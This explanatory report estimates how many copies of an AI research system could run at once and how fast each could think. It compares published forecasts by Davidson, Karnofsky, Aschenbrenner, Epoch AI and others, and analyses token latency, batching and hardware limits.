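# Parallel Copies, Serial Speed and the Collective Scale of AI Researchers

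## Background: copies, speed and the idea of an AI research workforce

An AI research workforce is a large number of copies of one AI system, all doing research at the same time. A program that runs on one computer can also run on a thousand, so whoever builds an AI system able to do a human researcher's job could run as many copies as their computers can handle. Each copy might also work faster than a person.

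*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) traces speculation of this kind to Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They estimate that if AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer already has the computing power for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

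### Models, copies and computing power

The systems in question are language models, programs that take in text and continue it. A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and it writes them one at a time. The next token depends on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Training sets these numbers. The developer's computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks, and after each batch they adjust the weights slightly to improve the output. Inference means running the model after training.

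A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. It has the same weights as every other copy but its own task and its own working text, meaning the instructions, documents and notes it works from. An agent is a copy that works towards a goal in steps, using tools. It might write code, run it, read the error message and try again. AI companies already run large numbers of agents under human direction. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at the leading companies hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some hand over all their coding. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

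Making another copy of a trained model costs almost nothing, because the weights are a file. A model with ten trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 20 terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) contrasts this with producing a new human worker, which takes nine months of gestation and then two or three decades before productive work begins. It puts the cost of raising a child to 18 in the United States at between $216,000 and $252,000. Hardware limits the number of digital minds, much as food and medicine limit the size of a human population.

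The main expense is hardware. A copy needs chips and electricity for as long as it works, because every token it writes requires a new calculation with the weights. Once a company's machines are all in use, running more copies requires more machines. But running one copy takes very little computing power compared with training the model, which is why the number of copies can get so large. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that when a training run ends, the developer can use the same chips for inference, running probably hundreds of thousands of copies at once at the time of writing.

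### How copies differ from human colleagues

Four properties set such a workforce apart from a human one: copying on demand, speed, shared weights, and the transfer of skills without schooling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed all four in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and his list is available in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A more recent list appears in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026).

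A laboratory that can copy AI researchers on demand can start a hundred more for an afternoon and stop them in the evening. It can also copy a researcher in the middle of a project. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copy includes the memory state as well as the program. An agent that has spent a day reading a code base and the logs of failed experiments can therefore become fifty agents that have already done that reading, whereas human children do not inherit what their parents learned.

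Bostrom notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, seven orders of magnitude faster. This does not make a language model ten million times faster than a person, because producing a single token takes an immense number of elementary operations. A more useful measure is serial speed, s, which is how fast one copy gets through a chain of thought or work, as a multiple of a human's pace. At s = 10, a copy does a year of human thinking in about five weeks. Sotala observes that even a mind only 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year.

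Copies with the same weights have the same abilities and probably much the same dispositions. Bostrom expects a "copy clan" with a common goal to avoid most of the friction of human groups. Part of that friction is free riding. In a large group, one member's effort hardly affects the result, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others, and the group has to spend effort on enforcement. Sotala adds that copies should misunderstand each other less, since they all attach the same concepts to the same words. But he notes that copies of a self-interested mind, such as a human brain uploaded to a computer, might cooperate no better than people do. Copies with the same weights also have the same blind spots. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell of the research institute Epoch AI suggests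 that a hundred Einsteins might have needed longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Skill transfer is the property of copies that least resembles anything in human life. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He notes that this needs a common format for memories, which copies of one model have and unrelated systems may lack. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to transfer skills. Developers can store what a copy saw and did and train other copies on the record, or the copies can pool their weight adjustments. A known weakness of the first method is that a record of somebody else's decisions does not always contain enough to learn how to make them. The weights of current language models do not normally change while the models work, so a lesson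 stays in one copy's working text until somebody passes the text on or trains the model with it.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In the same book, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* specifies that their joint performance must vastly outstrip that of any present cognitive system across many general domains. A few hundred agents working on a company's code would not meet that standard. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things other animals cannot.

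The first two forms cover the copies' speed, s, and their number, N, which is a matter of collective intelligence. The argument can begin with copies that are no cleverer than a good human researcher. The forms are not fully separate, since Bostrom thinks that each could eventually produce the others, and a large enough workforce of human-level copies might well design a system of higher quality.

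Making one worker faster has different effects from adding more workers. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the search. Extra workers help when a task can be split into parts, but communication between the parts adds overhead. The notes' conclusion is that a fast system can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. The obvious exception is a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches, although, according to the notes, one fast mind could also try varied approaches one after another. The exception hardly applies to identical copies, since they start with the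 same knowledge and approach.

### The argument

The case for expecting a great deal from an AI research workforce has a simple form:

1. An AI system can do the work of a human researcher.
2. Many copies of that system can run at the same time.
3. Each copy can work fast, at a human pace or well above it.
4. The work of the copies adds up.
5. Therefore research speeds up greatly.

For AI research, people often make the stronger claim that progress will keep accelerating, because faster research yields better and cheaper AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. This is the "intelligence explosion" in the title of Chan and colleagues' paper. The claim needs further assumptions about how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and one can accept the five steps above without accepting it.

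The starting assumption that an AI system matches a human researcher does not yet hold for the whole job, but progress has been quick. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum score fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Reproducing a study is much easier than conceiving one, though. Chan and colleagues estimate that the best current systems can do AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that take them seconds in 2023. They also report that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest flagship, fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can complete.

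Training a model costs far more than running a copy of it, so many copies can run at once. Few people dispute this. The number of copies and their speed depend on engineering and price. The most disputed premise is that the copies' work combines into faster research progress.

Trammell's objection starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. Doubling all of a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, since the second set of workers and machines can do exactly what the first set does. Doubling the inputs of a research programme may not double its useful output, because if both teams do the same work, they produce two copies of one paper, and the second is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time, and combine the results. Standard economic models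 of automated research allow for diminishing returns, but they assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible for the number of researchers that automation would bring.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* went further, claiming that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000 and that adding more scientists now achieves next to nothing. The figures came from the commenter's own unpublished count, and other readers attributed the decline to the easy discoveries having been made first. One of them also asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank back to its size in the 1700s. Chan and colleagues similarly say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer researchers or they worked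 ten times slower. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks headcount hardly matters, but it is much weaker evidence that going from thousands of researchers to millions would speed up progress, because the newcomers would need useful work that the first few thousand were not already doing.

### Raw and effective labour

A simple piece of accounting keeps the size of the workforce apart from its usefulness. Raw labour is the number of copies times their serial speed:

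raw labour = N × s

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed relative to a human gives the number of human-equivalent researchers, which is how many human researchers would do the same amount of work. A hundred thousand copies working at ten times human speed supply the raw labour of a million people.

Speed here has to mean useful work per unit of time, which a high token rate does not guarantee. Forethought considers the possibility that the first systems to match human experts will need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. In that case, s would be far below 1. At s = 1/3,000, ten million copies would amount to about 3,300 researchers, roughly the staff of one large laboratory. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of research capacity by itself. Forethought expects the thinking time needed to fall quickly after those first systems.

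Effective labour is the part of raw labour that moves the research forward, and it is smaller than N × s. Some copies repeat what others have done. Others wait for an experiment to finish, or for chips to run it on, since experiments draw on the same limited stock of computing power. Checking by more copies does not catch errors that all copies share, and coordination takes up working time. Economists who study human research express part of the loss as an exponent, λ, on headcount. The losses also depend on how raw labour is split between number of copies and speed. A million copies at human speed and ten thousand copies at a hundred times human speed have the same N × s, but the smaller group needs to divide and coordinate its work far less.

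A million human researchers would lose much of their labour in the same ways, so AI copies could do better or worse than people. Trammell thinks copies may be much easier to coordinate than humans, because new ones can start with identical weights and working text and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He expects a large but limited one-time gain from this, because at any moment there is some number of researchers beyond which adding more doesn't help, and raising that number is itself a research problem. He thinks hardly anyone has studied what that number is for AI agents. He proposes to measure it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and finding the size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way.

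## How many copies could be run

Estimates of the size of an AI research workforce all come from one division:

human-equivalent researchers = available computing power ÷ computing power needed to do one researcher's work

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication inside a chip. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. The number of copies that could run is the available computing power divided by the amount each copy needs, and both figures are uncertain. Outsiders have to estimate a company's chip count from press reports, and nobody knows how much computation a future system will need to do a researcher's job. Forecasters have started from the chips used to train a model, from the amount of text a company's models write, and from estimates of how much computation the human brain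 does.

### Reusing the training cluster

Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out how many copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, could run on the chips that had trained it. His calculation is in a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023):

1. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. If the training lasted four months, or about ten million seconds, the cluster performed 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
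3. Writing one token with GPT-4 takes about 10¹² FLOP.
4. The cluster could therefore write about 3 million tokens a second.
5. At ten tokens a second per copy, that is 300,000 copies.

The figure of 10¹² FLOP per token follows from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for dividing computing power between model size and training text. Under this rule, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with W weights needs 6 × W × 20W, or 120W², operations. A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore corresponds to a model with 500 billion weights. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 10¹² operations for a model of this size.

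The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. Training costs six operations for every weight and token, writing costs two for every weight, and so:

tokens per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ training time in seconds

With ten trillion training tokens and ten million seconds, the answer is again 3 million. If a company trains its next model on ten times as much text in the same time, its new cluster can run ten times as many copies, even though each copy needs more compute. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training text as GPT-4, and that GPT-6 would have ten times as much of both as GPT-5. He therefore expected that OpenAI could run millions of copies of GPT-5 and tens of millions of GPT-6. If GPT-6 were as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow from hundreds to tens of millions.

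Davidson's figure of ten tokens a second comes from his definition of an expert-level system as one where the calculation behind each token is worth a tenth of a second of a human expert's thought. GPT-4 fell short of that, so the 300,000 copies are not equivalent to 300,000 human researchers. Davidson also notes that the cluster's memory could not hold 300,000 sets of weights. It doesn't have to, because one set can serve many copies at the same time, each with its own text.

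Holden Karnofsky did a similar division in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), for an imagined human-level system around 2036. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to 300 million copies for a year each. The number that could run at once depends on how long the training lasted. A cluster that did the training in four months could run nearly a billion copies, which would finish the 300 million years of work in another four months. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s was a tenth of the central estimate in his source, Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" for AI. Using that estimate instead reduces the total running time to 30 million years.

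### Counting tokens

Once a company serves millions of users, the amount of text its models write is another measure of its capacity. Epoch AI used this measure in 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, meaning human-equivalent workers on tasks that OpenAI's models could already do.

Epoch started from press reports suggesting that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. About 480,000 of these were running models, and the rest were used for training and experiments. Epoch assumed that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their maximum rate, which comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, which would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP. On these assumptions, the chips could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

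An estimate from usage data was similar. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. If the average message was 4,000 tokens long and outside software calling the model added another 25% to the total, GPT-5 was writing about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two calculations into a median estimate of 19 trillion.

Epoch then estimated the number of tokens in a human working day in two ways. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may be worth less than a token of human thought. The second estimate uses software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million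 workers.

Epoch kept both conversions because the ratio of tokens to human work varies by task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human would use in thinking through the same text. Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For research, the METR conversion seems the better guide because it counts all the tokens a model uses on a piece of technical work, including false starts, though it covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

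Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had used prices to reach a much larger number. In Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), he expected tens of millions of chips equivalent to the A100, the H100's predecessor, to be available by 2027. An A100 cost about a dollar an hour, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion tokens an hour would therefore match 167 million people working day and night, which he rounded up to 200 million. Reserving half the chips for experiments left 100 million.

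Aschenbrenner expected a trillion tokens an hour in 2027. That is 24 trillion a day, only a little more than Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone in 2025. Yet he equated this amount with 200 million workers, while Epoch equated a similar amount with 7 million.

### Comparing chips with brains

The oldest method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, without using token counts. A common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough for about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch's own estimate of seven million is 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded figure, not around 500 times as Epoch states.

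Working hours account for part of the remaining gap. Epoch assumes a digital worker works eight hours a day, but the chips run for 24. Running all day, 116,000 brains would do the work of about 350,000 people on eight-hour days, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20. Epoch's main estimate therefore implies that GPT-5 does human work with about a twentieth of the brain's computing power. That may be right for the tasks GPT-5 can do, but it is weak evidence about tasks it cannot do however long it thinks, which in 2025 included much of research. The brain figure is also very uncertain, and Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run one copy was ten times lower.

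Even 100,000 copies would be a lot of researchers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to consider a scenario with 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. A company with 1,000 staff would then have only 30,000 copies.

### The published estimates side by side

The best-known description of such a workforce is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He defined it in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). By this definition, the computing power used to train the model can run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size he expected by about 2027. He does not show a calculation for these figures. In the 2026 essay, he also asks the reader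 to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) repeated the 50 million when reporting on the essay, but Amodei uses the number as a thought experiment and does not derive it.

The table also includes these figures. Its entries from before 2025 are forecasts made when the largest models were much smaller than today's.

| Source | Date | Computing power counted | Assumption about one worker | Result |
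|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | 2022 (past forecast, for about 2036) | Training cluster of the first human-level system | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 300 million copy-years of work |
| Davidson, Planned Obsolescence | 2023 (past forecast for GPT-5 and GPT-6) | Training cluster | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 copies of GPT-4; millions of GPT-5; tens of millions of GPT-6 |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | 2024 (past forecast, for 2027) | Tens of millions of A100 equivalents, half of them kept for experiments | 100 tokens a minute | 100 million human-equivalents, day and night |
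| Amodei | 2024 (past forecast, for about 2027), repeated in 2026 | Training cluster | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions of instances |
| Forethought | March 2025 | Training cluster of a leading model | About 10 words a second | Probably hundreds of thousands of copies; many millions within a few years |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 240,000 tokens, or 0.8 to 8 million, per eight-hour day | 7 million digital workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
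| Epoch AI, from the brain | 2025 | The same chips | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | About 100,000 workers |
| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | One leading developer's computing power | Expert level at roughly today's running costs | At least millions of top researchers |

The results are in different units. A copy may do more or less work than a person. A digital worker does the work of one person, but only on tasks that AI can already do. Amodei's instances are faster than people, so a million of them would supply the raw labour of 10 to 100 million people.

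### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates differ mostly because forecasters assume different numbers of tokens are equivalent to an hour of human work. To show this, the next table divides the same supply of 19 trillion tokens a day by each published conversion, assuming the workers work around the clock.

| Conversion | Tokens per hour of human work | Workers, day and night |
|---|---|---|
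| Aschenbrenner: 100 tokens a minute | 6,000 | 132 million |
| Epoch: human thinking speed | 30,000 | 26 million |
| Davidson: 10 tokens a second | 36,000 | 22 million |
| Epoch: GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.8 to 8 million |

The same chips yield a workforce about 170 times smaller at the bottom of the table than at the top. Three of the conversions are based on how people think or on a definition, and only the last is based on observing a model at work. The last also gives the smallest workforce, because a model that reasons at length before it acts writes many tokens for each useful step. Aschenbrenner expected models to use more tokens for harder work, but he thought that counting a human as 100 tokens a minute already allowed for this. GPT-5's record on METR's tasks suggests that it did not. If the first expert-level systems need as much thinking time as Forethought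 considers possible, the workforce would be much smaller still.

However, GPT-5 probably needs less computation per token than Davidson assumed, which would allow more copies to run. Davidson assumed ten times as much as for GPT-4, or 10¹³ FLOP, but Epoch's guess for the actual GPT-5 is 17 to 100 times lower. Aschenbrenner assumed that computation per token would stay flat, and his reasoning has held up better. Under Chinchilla scaling, the number of weights grows only with the square root of training compute, and he expected more efficient algorithms to offset that growth. In 2024, developers were already paying less to use GPT-4 than they had paid for GPT-3 at its release.

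Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors, also limits how many copies can run. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the weights and the stored record of the copy's working text. When the text is long, the processors are idle much of the time, so a count of FLOP overstates what the chip can do. Epoch accounts for this only roughly, by assuming that chips run well below their maximum rate. It points to *AI 2027*, a forecast by the group AI Futures, as an attempt to model total memory bandwidth directly. The problem is probably worse for research agents than for chatbots, because an agent that has read a large code base and a day of experiment logs has a very long working text.

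Estimates also differ in which chips they count. Epoch's 7 million workers would run on the chips that serve OpenAI's customers. If the company gave a tenth of those chips to research, it could run 700,000 workers. It could add the chips it uses for training and experiments, but then the researchers would have no chips left for their experiments.

Counting only one company's chips may also underestimate how many copies could be run. Suppose a company has an AI system that can do any job a person can do from a computer. The company could use the money its copies earn to outbid other customers for rented chips, then run more copies on them. Epoch AI gives a sense of the margin by comparing the cost of an hour's worth of debugging, which is $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. If a second company had a similar system, the two would bid against each other, but whichever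 won, the chips would run AI workers. If somebody stole the weights, anyone with enough chips could run copies. The relevant number would then be the world's stock of chips.

The reply is that expanding beyond the training cluster would take time. The company would have no income from the AI's services until customers decided to buy them, and long contracts already tie up much of the world's rented computing power. A government, or a company worried about theft, might refuse to put the weights on machines it does not control. Two or three developers with similar systems would only double or triple the count. These are good reasons to base estimates for the first few months on the training cluster, and those months may matter most if the copies start immediately on AI research. But how long the delay would last is unclear, and the case for counting more of the world's chips gets stronger each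 month the system is in use.

### An update for late 2026

Epoch's estimate dates from 2025, and OpenAI's computing power has presumably grown since. Its spending on computing power rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, a factor of about 2.2. The calculation below projects from this spending, assuming that the number of chips running its models grew by the same factor over the following year. Epoch cautions that the growth might slow.

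1. The 480,000 H100 equivalents become about 1.04 million.
2. They perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day instead of 10²⁵.
3. If the cost per token has not changed, the supply rises from 19 trillion to about 41 trillion tokens a day.
4. At 240,000 tokens per working day, that is about 170 million digital workers. At GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks, it is between 5 and 51 million.
5. Epoch's combined estimate of 7 million rises in proportion to about 15 million.

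This figure is consistent with Chan and colleagues' "at least millions". Even a tenth of this figure, 1.5 million copies, would be 150 times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at the leading AI companies, not all of whom are researchers.

The number of copies depends less on the doubling of the hardware than on how many tokens research would take. METR's tasks are software tasks with a clear goal, and open-ended research could need much more thinking and more failed attempts. At ten million tokens for each hour of human work, ten times the top of the METR range, OpenAI's whole projected fleet would supply about 170,000 researchers working day and night, and a tenth of the fleet would supply 17,000.

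## How fast one copy can think

A language model cannot start on its next token until it has finished the one before. The time per token, called token latency, therefore determines how fast a single copy can think, however many others are running. GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, writes 52 tokens a second at its highest reasoning setting, according to *All Releases*, a comparison of AI models by the measurement company Artificial Analysis. A processor running at two billion cycles a second completes almost 40 million cycles in the time the model takes to write one token.

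### Where the time goes

A model consists of layers, often about 100, and each layer works on the output of the previous one. In every layer, the chip has to fetch large tables of weights from memory and multiply them by the numbers that represent the text. If several chips share the model, they also have to exchange results.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt works through a small case in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), with 16 tables of 4,096 by 4,096 weights on one A100 chip. Reading the half gigabyte of weights takes 330 microseconds (millionths of a second) and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

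On a single chip, memory sets a minimum for any model:

minimum time per token = bytes of active weights ÷ memory bandwidth

Active weights are those the model uses for a given token. The calculation for a model with 70 billion weights, all of them active, on one H100 goes as follows:

1. At one byte per weight, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes.
2. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so this takes 21 milliseconds.
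3. The model can write at most 47 tokens a second.
4. The arithmetic is two operations per weight, or 140 billion. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it takes 0.14 milliseconds.

Splitting the model over 24 chips cuts the reading time to 0.9 milliseconds, which by itself would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. But Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that such a model, Llama 3 70B, can write at most 152 tokens a second on 24 H100s. The chips have to combine their partial results after each multiplication, and Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer. Each exchange takes about 6.8 microseconds to set up, and starting the next computation takes another 4. Over 80 layers, this adds up to 3.5 milliseconds, which would limit the model to about 290 tokens a second even if reading and arithmetic took no time. Adding chips shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges,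 so beyond a certain number it slows the model down. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth reduces the time per token by 20% or less when the working text is short.

Newer chips also generate tokens far more slowly than their memory allows. In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) tested the open model GLM-5 on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together read 64 terabytes a second. At one byte per weight, GLM-5 has to read 42 gigabytes for each token, so memory alone would allow about 1,500 tokens a second. The best conventional software at that precision reached 136. Much of the delay came from the software, since a program called TileRT reached 494 by keeping one process running continuously on the chips instead of starting thousands of small ones in turn.

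Long working texts slow a copy further, because their stored record must also be read for each token. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, whose weights fill 244 gigabytes. With 100,000 tokens of working text, each copy adds 36 gigabytes to what must be read per token, so with more than about seven copies, the records take longer to read than the weights. The median input is 140,000 tokens in the recorded coding-agent sessions that Shan and colleagues are turning into a benchmark.

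### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Since the chip spends most of its time reading weights, it can use each reading for many copies at once. This is called batching. In Steinhardt's small case, processing 256 texts together takes 400 microseconds, hardly longer than processing one. Erdil expresses the time per token on a single chip as the larger of two quantities:

reading time = bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

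arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed

As the batch grows, the arithmetic takes longer, but loading the weights from memory does not. Extra copies therefore add almost no time until the batch is large enough for the two times to be equal. For an H100 with two-byte weights, that batch size is about 300, and *How fast can an LLM go?* gets 295 in a similar calculation. Savings in practice are smaller but still large. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6.

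To speed up each copy, an operator has to make the batches smaller or spread the model over more chips, and both waste capacity. The waste grows slowly at first and then very steeply. Erdil modelled GPT-4 using an unofficial description of its design. In that model, a good compromise uses 100 H100s to run 213 copies at 61 tokens a second each, while the fastest possible setting uses 460 H100s to run a single copy at 106 tokens a second.

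Shan and colleagues measured a less extreme trade-off. Raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second per user reduced each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Each copy ran ten times faster, but the same chips could run only about one three-hundredth as many copies, so raw labour, N × s, fell by a factor of 30.

Smaller increases in speed can be much cheaper. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic offered a fast mode for its model Claude Fable 5.2, with up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price. The price to customers is not the same as Anthropic's cost of running the model, but it suggests that a laboratory could double the pace of its copies without giving up most of them.

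### What makes a copy faster

Speculative decoding produces several tokens each time the weights are read. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and then the small model guesses again. The rule for accepting guesses preserves the large model's output distribution, so quality does not fall. Erdil found that large models accept 70% to 90% of the guesses. In his model, the preferred setting for Llama 3.1 405B speeds up from 35 to 71 tokens a second at 80% acceptance, at a slightly higher cost per token.

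Smaller models are faster too. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Google's PaLM models fit the rule well. The version with 540 billion weights took 32 milliseconds per token at best, and the version with 8 billion took 4.

A sparse model uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights (about 3%), according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. A copy running alone therefore has far fewer weights to read. In a batch, different texts use different weights, so most of this saving disappears. If each text used a random 3% of the weights, a batch of 100 texts would use about 95% of them.

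Some chips hold the weights in memory on the chip itself, which is far faster than the separate memory beside an ordinary processor. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of this memory. Shan and colleagues give its bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes a second, about 2,600 times that of a B200. OpenAI's Ultrafast service uses Cerebras chips to run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, which OpenAI says is up to 14 times the standard speed (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Speed increases much less than bandwidth does, which fits Erdil's finding that bandwidth is only part of what limits speed.

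Text-diffusion models start with a blank or scrambled draft of a passage and revise many of its tokens in each pass, instead of writing one token at a time. Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception, wrote 1,075 tokens a second, the highest speed of the 87 models in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a ranking based on Artificial Analysis's measurements.

### Speeds in 2026

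| System | Tokens per second | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 52 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* |
| Claude Sonnet 5, highest setting | 79 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | MEO Advisors |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | MEO Advisors |
| GLM-5 with TileRT, one user on eight chips | 340 to 494 | Shan and colleagues |
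| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | OpenAI's claim |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | MEO Advisors |

The figure for Ultrafast is the least certain. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that it is a maximum, that OpenAI published no method showing how many requests reach it, and that the service had no announced price. Dividing 750 by 14 gives a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, close to the measured speed of GPT-6 Astra. Large models on ordinary services thus seem to run at roughly 50 to 80 tokens a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* derives a similar speed from the hardware. A multiplication that uses a chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds, and a typical model needs about 200 in a row for each token, which allows 50 tokens a second.

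### Compared with a person

GPT-6 Astra is either six times as fast as a person or a little over half as fast, depending on how human thought is counted. The usual figure of 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second, comes from a 1990 study by Rodney Korba that Steinhardt uses in *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023). This figure counts only the words in the clipped fragments in which people think. When Korba expanded the fragments into full sentences, the rate was about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. Language models write out their reasoning more fully than people do in these fragments, so the comparison with full sentences may be fairer, though neither comparison measures how much thinking a token contains.

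Timing a whole task avoids this problem:

time for a task = tokens needed ÷ tokens per second

If a model writes tokens ten times as fast as a person thinks them but needs ten times as many, the two finish at the same time. Token counts vary a lot between models. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, found that GPT-6 Astra completed a typical coding run 43.4% faster than GPT-5.6 Sol and used 42.7% fewer tokens, so almost all of the speedup seems to come from writing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in its coding index. However, Astra solved only 63.3% of GitLab's tasks, against 76.7% for Sol, so its token saving per solved task was smaller, at about 31%.

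GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software work that takes a person an hour, which allows a rough comparison of their speeds. Generating that many tokens takes between 32 minutes and more than five hours at 52 tokens a second, or between 2 and 22 minutes at 750 tokens a second.

Copies also work longer hours. A copy that runs all the time works 168 hours a week, so at the same speed it gets 4.2 times as much done as a person who works 40. The table lists the yardsticks, with human pace set to 1.

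| Yardstick | 52 tokens a second | 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Thought at 380 words a minute | 6 | 90 |
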